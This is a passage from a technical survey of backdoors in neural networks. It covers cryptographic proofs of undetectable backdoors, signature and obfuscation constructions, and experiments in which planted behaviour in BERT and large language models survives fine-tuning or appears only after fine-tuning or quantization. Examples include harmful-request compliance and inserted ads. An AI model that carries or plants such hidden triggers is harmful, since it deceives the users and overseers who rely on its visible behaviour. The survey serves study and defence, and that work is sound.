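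The first layer compressed 784 pixel values to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is about 0.57, ignoring constants and logarithms. Starting from even odds, someone using a test with an advantage of 0.57 would guess correctly about 78% of the time. The researchers left the exact distance for future work. The sum-of-squares test gives some idea of the lower end. Its two averages differ by 256, while the total typically fluctuates by about 630, so its advantage is about 0.16, enough to guess correctly 58% of the time.

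The bound on strength is no better. Here 2^(n/m) is about 8 and √(nm) is 448, so their ratio is about 0.02 even before dividing by β. The network's leaky ReLU activation multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, and the full theorem divides the bound by another 100 for each layer that uses it. At this size, the theorem guarantees neither that the backdoor is hard to detect nor that the key is useful. The demonstration shows that the cancellation works and that the network can still learn a useful task.

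The calculation is quite different for a larger input, such as a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. If a first layer compressed them to 500 numbers, √(m/n) would be about 0.06 and 2^(n/m) would be about 2³⁰¹, which would outweigh √(nm) and a lot of distortion. The theorem could therefore be meaningful for networks of a realistic size, if they still performed well after so much random compression. The Fashion-MNIST experiment doesn't test whether they would.

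### The search for collisions

In a separate experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues tested whether known algorithms could find vectors that cancel as well as the planted one. They used a single layer with 100 inputs and searched for vectors with entries of −1, 0 or 1. The table gives the remaining size of Az, so smaller numbers are better for the attacker.

| Outputs of the layer (m) | Planted vector | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Algorithm C |
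|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Algorithm A picks the shortest column of the matrix. The other two algorithms come from earlier research on the same problem, and the table gives their best result from 100 runs. Algorithm B did best, but the remainder it left was still about 190 million to 390 million times as large as with the planted vector. Bogdanov and colleagues give the strength as roughly a billion.

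They also tried LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices. It can recover the planted vector if the cancellation is too precise, which limits how small the attacker can make κ. In their trials with up to 50 inputs, LLL failed as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3). They expect rounding errors to make LLL fail on larger matrices, but have not shown this.

These strengths far exceed what the theorem promises because, as the researchers explain, the backdoored and honest matrices are no longer statistically close when κ is very small. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, an honest matrix would usually cancel some vector to within a κ of about 0.001, but almost never to within the billionth or less used here. A test with unlimited time could try all 2¹⁰⁰ vectors and recognize the backdoor by finding one that the matrix cancels this closely.

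Nobody can carry out such a search, and Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test would work either, though they don't prove this. The large strengths in the table therefore lack the statistical guarantee that distinguishes their theorem from the earlier ones.

Every row of a backdoored matrix passed a test of whether its entries still looked normally distributed. This is weak evidence, because the test examines the overall distribution of the numbers in a row, while the backdoor depends on their sum after z gives each one a sign.

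### Frozen random layers and networks in use

Bogdanov and colleagues argue that a frozen random layer is a natural choice. Random compression leaves fewer numbers to train and approximately preserves the distances between inputs (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). Random Fourier features were a popular practical method before anyone studied backdoors in them. Other researchers have also limited how much their networks stretch differences between inputs, to make the networks more robust. A competent engineer could therefore build such a network for honest reasons. These precedents don't establish that the design is common among the networks people rely on, and Bogdanov and colleagues give no figures for its use.

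The first layer of the digit reader described earlier starts with random weights, but training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that networks are usually trained this way and call their construction a proof of concept. They leave open whether a supplier could plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in the starting weights that would survive training.

Even small weight changes could do a lot of damage to the 2026 construction. Suppose the first layer compresses 784 values to 50, so that the theorem allows each row to cancel z to within about 0.0005. If training changed every weight by only 0.001, in directions unrelated to z, the sum for a typical row would move by about 0.03, more than fifty times that margin. The row would still cancel z far better than an honest row, whose sum would typically be about 28, but the key holder would lose most of his advantage over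 other attackers.

The theorems apply less directly to downloaded checkpoints. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box proofs compare a suspect layer with a known random distribution, whereas nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights in a pretrained model. It also criticizes the lack of experiments on real architectures. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) has since set out to implement the cosine construction, though random Fourier features are still a single, untrained hidden layer.

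The proofs therefore don't cover most of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey who fine-tuned a third-party model, unless those models contained frozen random layers. They apply most directly to a customer of a managed training service who orders a network with such a layer and lets the provider draw the layer's weights.

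## Proofs in which the supplier edits the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved in 2022 that a supplier who can edit a finished classifier can add a backdoor that nobody can find by querying the classifier. This works for any classifier, including one without a frozen random layer. The proof applies to customers who query a hosted model, but not to those who download a checkpoint and can read its weights. A 2024 paper uses complex cryptography to hide a backdoor, in theory, from someone who can read the weights, and a May 2026 paper attempts this for ordinary image classifiers.

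### A checksum on twelve bits

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a version that needs no cryptography. The supplier takes an honest classifier and adds a small checking circuit that runs beside it. The combined network gives the classifier's usual answer unless the input passes the check, in which case it gives the answer the supplier wants.

Suppose an input has 12 bits, which the supplier divides into four groups of three. He picks a secret bit for each group, say 1, 1, 0 and 0. An input passes if the number of ones is odd in the groups with secret bit 1 and even in the groups with secret bit 0. Take the input

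101 100 011 111.

The first group has two ones but needs an odd number, and the last has three but needs an even number. The supplier flips the final bit of each of these groups and gets 100 100 011 110, which passes. One bit, here the first, then determines the network's answer, with 1 meaning approval. To get a refusal, the supplier would flip the first bit of the first group instead of its last, which gives 001 100 011 110.

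With four groups, one input in 16 would pass by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using about 2,048 groups, which reduces the chance to 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸. The supplier changes at most one bit in each group, plus one more to set the answer. If the inputs are ordinary numbers, their signs can serve as the bits.

Queries alone would practically never set off this checker. But the secret bits are part of the network, so anyone who examines its structure can find them. Anyone who knows the grouping can also recover them from a single triggered input by counting the 1s in each group.

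### A signature instead of a checksum

Digital signatures fix the second problem. A signature scheme has a private key, which its owner uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. Software companies use these schemes so that computers can confirm an update is genuine. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, even after seeing many signatures on other messages.

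The supplier treats each input as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y, and a stretch of n bits σ where a signature can go. If h is the honest classifier, the backdoored classifier h̃ computes

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

Setting y to 0 therefore gives +1, an approval, and setting it to 1 gives a refusal. To use the backdoor, the supplier chooses y, signs w and y together, and replaces σ with the signature. This changes at most n + 1 bits. The network contains only the public key.

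Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures. An image for the digit reader has 784 pixels, so a signature would fit in the lowest bits of their brightness values without changing any pixel by more than one step out of 255.

The clean and backdoored classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding a difference requires forging a signature. A tester who sends queries gets the same answers from both, and both have the same accuracy on held-out data. Even a tester who can read the whole network, including the signature checker and its public key, can't find an input on which the two classifiers disagree.

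The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Bogdanov and colleagues call this the minimal cryptographic assumption. It is much safer than assuming that one particular problem is hard, since almost all of cryptography would fail if it were false.

### Customers who try to copy the trigger

In the cosine construction, an applicant could steal the key after having one profile cleaned. A signature, however, is valid only for her own application, so even a thousand cleaned forms would not help her clean another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

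The exact definition compares an attacker who has only the network with one who can also ask the supplier for triggered versions of any inputs she chooses. A backdoor is non-replicable if the second attacker has at most a negligible advantage in producing a new triggered input. The definition has to be comparative because the original classifier may have ordinary adversarial examples, which either attacker could find.

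To prove it, Goldwasser and colleagues show how the attacker without examples can make her own. She generates a new pair of keys, replaces the supplier's public key in the network with her own, and signs as many inputs as she wants. She then runs the other attacker's method on this modified network. Any new input it finds can't contain a valid signature, because that would be a forgery. The input must exploit some weakness of the original classifier, so it also works on the supplier's network.

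This makes the backdoor more profitable for the dishonest firm, because each customer has to come back and pay again. It also limits the damage if the bank's staff notice a suspicious application, since they can't use it to construct others.

### What the added circuit reveals

The guarantee holds only for black-box access, because the signature checker has to be somewhere in the network. Layers of simple threshold units can compute any logical circuit, so the supplier can always build the checker out of weights. But the proof does not ensure that those weights look trained. An inspector might notice a block of units that has no connections to the rest of the classifier until the last step. Goldwasser and colleagues say they make no effort to hide the signature scheme from someone with the weights.

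With signatures based on lattice problems, the circuit needs only four layers, so it adds no depth to a network that already has four or more. Goldwasser and colleagues think such a circuit would look more like a trained network, but they have not proved it. A customer who specified the exact architecture could reject a network with extra units, as in the scenario of Gu and colleagues. If the supplier chose the architecture, the customer would have nothing to compare the network with.

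Eggen and colleagues describe a similar limit in work on language models. Researchers have compiled cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the standard design for such models, so that nobody without the key can bring out the hidden behaviour. That construction doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability either, so someone who inspects the weights may still notice the backdoor even if they can't trigger it.

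Fine-tuning cannot be relied on to destroy a checker that the recipient has not found, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes it. The rewritten network has one more layer and enough redundancy that altering any single weight has no effect. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the effect of changing it slightly, so every adjustment is zero. This works for any data and any measure of error, but it is easy to notice, because a recipient who tried to adapt the digit reader to letters would find that it learned nothing.

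### Obfuscating the whole network

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) hide the checker from someone who has all the weights. They use a form of obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing at a comparable speed but is very hard to understand. With their form, called indistinguishability obfuscation, if two circuits have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell which of them an obfuscated circuit came from.

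In their scenario, even an honest supplier obfuscates his networks, to protect his methods and the private data he trained on. He trains a network however he likes, converts it to a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest supplier does the same but adds a checker to the circuit before obfuscating it.

There is a difficulty here. A circuit with a working checker doesn't give the same outputs as a clean one, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the pair. Goldwasser and colleagues had considered this kind of obfuscation and judged that, used naively, it was too weak. Kalavasis and colleagues get around the problem with a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into one twice as long that still looks random. Their checker stores the generator's output for a secret seed. It takes over only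 if the input contains a seed that produces the stored string, together with a valid signature. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Replace the stored string with a truly random string of the same length. No efficient test can notice, because the generator's output looks random.
2. If the seed has λ bits, there are at most 2^λ outputs among 2^(2λ) possible strings. Almost certainly, no seed produces the random string, so the checker can never take over.
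3. A circuit with a dead checker gives the same outputs as the clean circuit. Pad the clean circuit to the same size, and nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

The backdoored network is therefore white-box undetectable among obfuscated networks. The signature also makes the backdoor non-replicable, since without it a customer could reuse the seed. The trigger goes into the least significant bits of the input. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues propose hiding it in the wording of a prompt through steganography, the concealment of one message inside another.

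Unlike the random-feature proofs, this one allows any training method. But Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and the amount of computation required explains why. The small digit reader performs 79,400 multiplications per image. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes more than a thousand logic gates, so the circuit would have at least about 80 million gates before obfuscation. The obfuscator is guaranteed only to run in time polynomial in that number, which could still be hopelessly slow.

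The theorem also compares a backdoored obfuscated network with an honest obfuscated network, so it doesn't cover someone who receives an ordinary checkpoint. Unexpectedly receiving a scrambled one would be an obvious reason to ask questions. Fine-tuning a network converted from an obfuscated circuit would probably be useless, so suppliers could hardly offer one to the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey who adapted third-party models. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether heuristic obfuscation that needs less computation could make the attack practical.

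### A sparse signal in the last layers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues, presents an attack on ordinary checkpoints called Sparse Backdoor. The attack starts with an honestly trained image classifier. The early part of the network, the encoder, turns an image into a list of d numbers called features. One or more fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, then turn the features into a score for each class. The attacker edits only these final layers.

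For a classifier with a single final layer, the attack has three steps:

1. Choose a secret direction s in the space of features. It has length 1 and only k non-zero entries, where k is at most about √d.
2. Search for a faint pattern that, when added to any image, makes the encoder shift the features along s. This pattern is the trigger, and it changes each pixel's brightness by at most 24 steps out of 255.
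3. Replace each class's list of weights wⱼ with wⱼ + ηⱼ + ξⱼs. Here ηⱼ is a list of independent random numbers with variance τ², and ξⱼ is a single random number with variance σ². Give the largest positive ξⱼ to the class that triggered images should receive.

An ordinary image has only a small component along s, so in theory its scores barely change. The trigger makes this component large. If it adds 10 units along s and ξⱼ is 0.8, 0.1 and −0.5 for three classes, their scores change by about 8, 1 and −5. If there are several final layers, the attacker repeats the edit in each, and the units with the largest positive coefficients pass the signal to the next layer.

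The noise ηⱼ contributes nothing to the attack and is there to make the proof work. Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones and dividing by τ gives a set of random vectors. These vary equally in all directions if the attacker added only noise, but have extra variance θ = σ²/τ² along the secret direction s if there is a backdoor. Telling these cases apart is the sparse principal component problem (Sparse PCA) from Goldwasser and colleagues' random ReLU construction.

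The reduction follows the same pattern as the cosine proof. Anyone with a detector for the backdoor could solve the underlying problem by multiplying its vectors by τ, adding them to the weights of a clean classifier, and running the detector on the result. For several layers, Choudhary and colleagues change one layer at a time and apply the same argument to each change.

The resulting guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures. The detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but the guarantee doesn't specify how fast. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove a negligible advantage, because some known algorithms for Sparse PCA run in less than exponential time, though still too slowly to count as efficient.

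### Nine classifiers and three detectors

Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets of small colour images: CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). On each, they used a small convolutional network, a larger one called ResNet-18, and a vision transformer (ViT). The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Attack success (%) |
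|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

The paper's summary gives an accuracy loss of 1.5 to 8.5 points, but the losses in its detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1. The attack was least reliable on traffic signs, where its success varied widely between runs. The edited weights also don't account for all of the attack's success. On SVHN, the trigger sent 28.6% of images to the chosen class even in the unaltered ConvNet, so there it partly worked as an ordinary adversarial example.

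The researchers then ran three published detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small pattern that makes the model assign images to one class, FeatureRE looks for traces in the features, and UNICORN looks for both. A detector's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of clean models it flags. The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, with an overall average of 0.12.

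An average of 0.12 is close to guessing, and with ten models of each kind, gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 can easily arise by chance. FeatureRE mostly flagged either every model or none, so it failed in this setting, and its score is little evidence of how well the backdoor was hidden. UNICORN sometimes did better, flagging five of the ten backdoored transformers for traffic signs and none of the clean ones.

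### A clean model that nobody publishes

Choudhary and colleagues made the "clean" models in this comparison by adding the noise ηⱼ to the original classifiers. Their theorem likewise establishes that a backdoored model is hard to tell from a noisy clean model. In their definition, Goldwasser and colleagues instead compare the backdoored model with whatever the honest training procedure produces.

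Choudhary and colleagues defend their choice because nobody knows the distribution of honestly pretrained weights, so a proof needs some other reference. They argue that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it classifies inputs. If noise leaves every classification unchanged, the noisy model is as clean as the original, and a sound detector must accept it. But a detector that flags the backdoored model must flag the noisy clean one about as often, raising false alarms. On their view, a single class of counterexamples is enough to defeat a detector, even if nobody would ever publish the noisy model.

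The noisy models behaved much like the originals. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.24 points, and they gave the same label for 97.17% to 99.97% of test images. The argument strictly requires agreement on every input, but random noise gives nobody a key, so it is reasonable to call these models clean.

The defence succeeds against a detector that has to be right about every possible network. A recipient only needs to know whether a particular file is what an honest supplier would have sent. She could reject every model with unexplained noise in its last layer, and if honest suppliers don't add such noise, she would not reject any of their models. The theorem doesn't rule this out. In practice she may be unable to apply the rule, since a little noise on top of irregular trained weights could be impossible to see. That would protect the attacker well, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

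### What accuracy and a trusted original reveal

The drop in accuracy is a more direct problem for the claim of undetectability, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test. On CIFAR-10, the noisy clean ResNet-18 scored 86.8% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across runs, while the backdoored version scored 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a cut-off at 84% would catch about nine in ten backdoored models and hardly ever flag a clean one. None of the three detectors came close to that on the same models.

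A recipient can use this test only if she knows what accuracy to expect. A supplier who advertises 78% and delivers 78% arouses no suspicion, though he may lose customers to better models. The vision transformer on CIFAR-10 lost 0.2 points of accuracy, which no recipient would notice, while the attack succeeded on 99.6% of triggered images.

A backdoor with a proof of undetectability can fail such a simple test because its signal is stronger than the proof allows. The theorem requires θ to be much smaller than k√(log d / t), where t is the number of weight lists that the attacker edits. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, d is 512, k is 22 and t is 10, so the limit is about 17. The paper reports values of θ between 419 and 1,164 times k for this architecture, or at least 9,200. These values are more than 500 times the limit, and those for the other two architectures also exceed their limits by large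 factors.

Choudhary and colleagues say that θ doesn't grow faster than k, which is compatible with a theorem about ever wider layers. This is true but doesn't help in practice, because if θ stayed at 419 times k with ten edited lists, it would fall below the limit only once d had about 760,000 digits.

At these settings, a recipient with a trusted copy of the original weights could easily find the backdoor by subtracting them from the weights she received. In ResNet-18, the squared length of the signal in each list would average at least 18 times that of the noise, so all ten differences would lie almost along a single line, whereas noise alone would give ten unrelated directions. Standard principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance, would distinguish the two cases. The proof allows the detector to know the original weights, so it permits this test, which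 succeeds only because the signal is far too strong for the theorem to apply.

However, a recipient who has a trusted original can use it, so she has little need for the test. The comparison is more useful to a hub or a researcher who checks repackaged copies of well-known models, though a copy may also differ for innocent reasons such as compression. If the attacker trained or fine-tuned the classifier himself, the clean version may exist only on his computer. The recipient must then judge the edited weights alone, and the evidence that she would miss the backdoor comes from the three detectors, because the theorem doesn't cover signals this strong.

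## Experiments with pretrained checkpoints and fine-tuning

A recipient who fine-tunes a downloaded checkpoint controls the last stage of its training but not the first. Nearly half of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey were in this position. The proofs cover little of what fine-tuning does to a backdoor, but experiments show that a planted behaviour can survive, especially if the attacker has prepared for fine-tuning. Some checkpoints behave well until the recipient fine-tunes or compresses them.

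### From American to Swedish traffic signs

Gu and colleagues tested both of their scenarios on traffic signs. For outsourced training, they used a network that finds signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They trained it on American images, some of which had a trigger the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The network classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs, depending on which of three triggers they used. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

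In the second experiment, a recipient downloads the American network and adapts it to five classes of Swedish signs. She keeps the convolutional layers, which pick out shapes and colours, and trains new final layers on clean Swedish images.

| Starting point for the Swedish network | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Accuracy on images with the trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7 | 70.2 |
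| Backdoored American network | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Backdoored network with a strengthened signal | 68.3 | 45.1 |

The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.5 points for the honest network. To increase the effect, the researchers found the units in the last convolutional layer that responded only to the trigger and multiplied their incoming weights by 20. Accuracy on triggered images then fell to about 25 points below the honest network's. The 25% figure in the paper's abstract therefore refers to this strengthened attack, not the original backdoor. The strengthening also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, which a careful recipient might have noticed.

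The backdoor survived partly because the recipient never retrained the layers that detected the trigger. She replaced the layers that turned the detection into an answer, so the attacker could make mistakes more likely but could no longer choose which mistake the network made. (This kind of retraining would remove Choudhary and colleagues' Sparse Backdoor, which lies in the final layers.) Keeping most layers fixed is still realistic. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model*, describe retraining only part of a model as more practical as models get larger.

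Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained such networks. The most popular repository at the time, the Caffe Model Zoo, listed 39 models on a wiki, which an attacker could have edited to add a model or redirect a link. A listing could include a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. But 22 of the linked model pages had no hash, and for one model the hash didn't match the file. That model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected that its author had forgotten to update the hash after changing the file, so the unreported mismatch is evidence of careless checking rather than an attack. Even a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the uploader meant to publish.

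### Preparing a backdoor for someone else's training

The test on Swedish signs was easy for the attacker because much of the network stayed the same. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) considered a recipient who retrains every weight. They used BERT, a language model commonly fine-tuned to classify text.

Their attacker prepares for the recipient's training in two ways. Let L_P measure how far the model is from giving the attacker's chosen label to triggered texts, and let L_FT measure its error on the recipient's task. The gradient of each, written ∇, shows how it changes with the weights. One step of fine-tuning with step size η changes L_P by approximately

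−η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT.

If the dot product is negative, L_P rises and the backdoor gets weaker. The attacker therefore trains the model to keep L_P low while penalizing negative values of this product. An attacker without the recipient's data can estimate L_FT from a public dataset for a similar task.

The attacker also prepares the trigger, which consists of rare words. The recipient's data will hardly contain these words, so fine-tuning will barely change the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. Before planting the backdoor, the attacker replaces these lists with the average of the lists for ten words that already suggest the label he wants, such as words of praise if he wants film reviews to be classified as positive.

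The table gives the results for both preparations together. The flip rate is the share of triggered texts that the fine-tuned model moved to the attacker's label. The clean score is accuracy for the sentiment task. For the other two tasks, it is macro F1, which gives each class equal weight.

| Task | Data available to the attacker | Flip rate (%) | Clean score | Clean score of an honest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
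| Sentiment | The recipient's dataset | 100 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| Sentiment | A different set of reviews (IMDb) | 100 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| Toxic comments | The recipient's dataset | 100 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Toxic comments | A different set of comments (Jigsaw) | 96.7 | 80.7 | 80.2 |
| Spam | The recipient's dataset | 57.8 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Spam | A different set of emails (Lingspam) | 60.5 | 68.8 | 99.0 |

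The preparation made a large difference when the attacker had only the IMDb reviews. Without it, training BERT on triggered examples, as Gu and colleagues had done with images, gave a flip rate of 14.5%. But with other review datasets, this simple method also reached 100%, so a backdoor can survive fine-tuning without special preparation.

Spam filters were harder to attack, even though the attacker inserted 30 trigger words into each email and only one into each film review. Kurita and colleagues suggest that the signs of spam are too obvious for a few odd words to outweigh. When the attacker didn't have the recipient's emails, the filter also became so poor that the recipient would probably have rejected it.

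The backdoor's strength also depended on the recipient's settings, and more aggressive fine-tuning weakened it without removing it. Raising the learning rate (the step size η) from 0.00002 to 0.00005 reduced the flip rate for sentiment from 100% to 65%. Using smaller batches as well lowered it to between 50% and 63%, but an honest model trained this way lost two points of accuracy.

These attackers did not know the recipient's settings and sometimes lacked her data, but they always knew her task. They could also choose triggers that occur in ordinary text. In one test where they had the recipient's dataset, they used the names of five technology companies as triggers, and the flip rate was again 100%. Customers who mention one of these companies in a review would then set off the backdoor without knowing it exists.

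### Repeated fine-tuning of newer models

More recent work on larger language models also finds that whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends on how the attacker prepared it. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, studied models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 families. In their tests, the recipient fine-tunes the model first on clean examples of the task the attacker targeted, then on tasks from different fields. After several rounds, earlier attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness, while the researchers' own attack, P-Trojan, kept more than 99%.

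P-Trojan searches for a trigger wording that makes clean and triggered examples push the model in similar directions, so that the recipient's clean training maintains the backdoor. It measures this similarity by the cosine of the angle between the gradients from the two kinds of example, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. An ordinary trigger had a similarity of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean film reviews. The optimized trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

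Cui and colleagues also prove a bound for a simplified model. If fine-tuning does not increase the error on the clean task, an update of size Δ raises the error on triggered inputs by at most

(β/2)Δ² − υGcΔ,

where c is the similarity and β, υ and G are positive constants. The bound rules out any weakening only while Δ is at most 2υGc/β, so tripling the similarity triples the size of update that the backdoor is sure to withstand. Larger updates may or may not weaken it. This fits Kurita and colleagues' results with a higher learning rate, but since nobody has measured the constants for a real model, the bound doesn't tell a recipient how much training would be enough.

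The researchers describe the first round of training, on clean examples of the targeted task, as the worst case for the attacker. But this round may suit P-Trojan well, because the attacker optimized the trigger on the same task. The later training on unrelated tasks is a better test of whether the backdoor lasts. The optimization also limits the attacker, because the search determines the trigger's wording. An attacker can't just choose a company's name as the trigger, for example, and must be able to add the optimized words to a prompt.

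The 2025 paper *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, by contrast, found that harmless fine-tuning could weaken an attacker's control over models trained to output a planted text of up to 10,000 characters when they received a trigger. Such a long text has to be reproduced exactly to be useful as code, so this attack may be more fragile than one that only switches a label.

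Attackers can also plant a backdoor in a pretrained model without knowing what task it will be fine-tuned for. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2025) describes backdoors that tie a trigger to a fixed internal representation instead of a label. In a clean BERT, adding a trigger word hardly changed a text's representation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 between the text with and without the trigger. In a backdoored BERT, that similarity was 0.08, and different texts containing the trigger had nearly identical representations, with a similarity of 0.99.

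A classifier built on this model would tend to give all texts containing the trigger the same label, whatever the classifier's task. The attacker wouldn't know in advance which label, but could plant several triggers with different representations and try them on the finished system. Fine-tuning also shifts the representations, so the attack still depends on those of texts with the same trigger staying close together after the recipient's training.

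### Fine-tuning that brings out the behaviour

An attacker can also use the recipient's training to trigger an attack, instead of designing the attack to survive it. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built language models that behave normally on delivery and misbehave after the recipient fine-tunes them on harmless data, without any further contact from the attacker. This is a planted attack but usually not a backdoor in the strict sense, because it needs no special input.

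To build such a checkpoint, the attacker repeatedly simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning on a general set of instructions. The attacker adjusts the starting weights so that the simulated fine-tuned model misbehaves while the starting model stays close to an honest one. Adding random noise to the weights during this process makes the misbehaviour more likely to appear after fine-tuning that differs from the simulation.

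One version inserted the name of a fast-food chain into 0.3% of its responses before fine-tuning. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the rate was 27.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and 65.3% for the somewhat larger Phi-2. Fine-tuning on a general set of instructions did not bring out the behaviour, probably because it taught the models to answer the same sort of question normally.

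A second version was meant to answer harmful requests. Fine-tuning often weakens refusals even in a model nobody has tampered with: Llama-3.2-3B without the attack complied with 4.4% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 11.0% to 42.7% afterwards, depending on the dataset. The attacked model went from 3.1% to between 55.5% and 94.7%. A third version, meant to refuse ordinary requests, was much less successful and refused at most 25.2% of them after fine-tuning.

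Gloaguen and colleagues' own figures show that the attack's success depends heavily on what the recipient chooses, although they call the attack robust to those choices. The table gives the percentage of Llama-3.2-1B responses that contain the advertisement, averaged over five runs. LoRA trains a small adapter instead of all the weights, and the optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

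| Recipient's choice | Medical questions | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 43.6 | 12.7 | 26.1 |
| 10,000 steps instead of 2,000 | 31.1 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 8.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Learning rate twice as high | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Learning rate one fifth as high | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Gradual start to the learning rate | 18.8 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
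| A different optimizer (Adafactor) | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| A different optimizer (SGD) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Doubling the learning rate nearly eliminated the behaviour. LoRA, which many people use to fine-tune large models, reduced it by a factor of five or more. Still, an attacker who publishes a popular checkpoint only needs some of its users to choose settings that preserve the behaviour. The researchers also tested these variations only on the advertising attack, not on the more successful attack on refusals.

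Knowing the recipient's task did not help this attacker. When he simulated fine-tuning on the same medical questions that the recipient later used, the advertisement appeared in only 2.1% of responses, compared with 40.1% when he used general instructions. The attack also needs considerable computing power because every step includes a simulated round of training. This limited the experiments to models of at most three billion parameters, while Yang and colleagues list open models with up to 180 billion. The rates may not be similar at that size.

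### Conversion to lower precision

Many recipients compress a model without ever fine-tuning it. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, often four, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. This rounds the weights, and many different weights round to the same value. For example, if weights are rounded to whole numbers, 1.6 and 2.4 both become 2.

An attacker can exploit this by building two models that differ before rounding but become identical afterwards. As Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) recount in *All-in-One*, Egashira and others did this for language models in 2024. They calculated how far each weight could move without changing the rounded result, then kept the weights within those limits during training. The full-precision model could then behave well while its compressed version did not. Later attacks extended the idea to GGUF, a file format for compressed models,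 and to pruning, which removes weights that seem unimportant.

Each of those attacks targeted one kind of conversion. In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues showed that a single checkpoint can be trained to misbehave after many kinds. During training, they simulated quantization by adding random noise to the weights, and pruning by deleting small weights or whole blocks of layers. They also simulated merging, in which a user combines the weights of two models. They trained the model to behave well when unaltered and to misbehave after any of these simulated changes.

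The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, with a separate checkpoint for each behaviour. The hidden behaviour in the last column is a backdoor that makes the model answer in Chinese when a prompt contains the trigger.

| Form of the model | Harmful requests answered (%) | Brand name inserted (%) | Triggered prompts answered in Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 4-bit quantization (NF4) | 76 | 97 | 95 |
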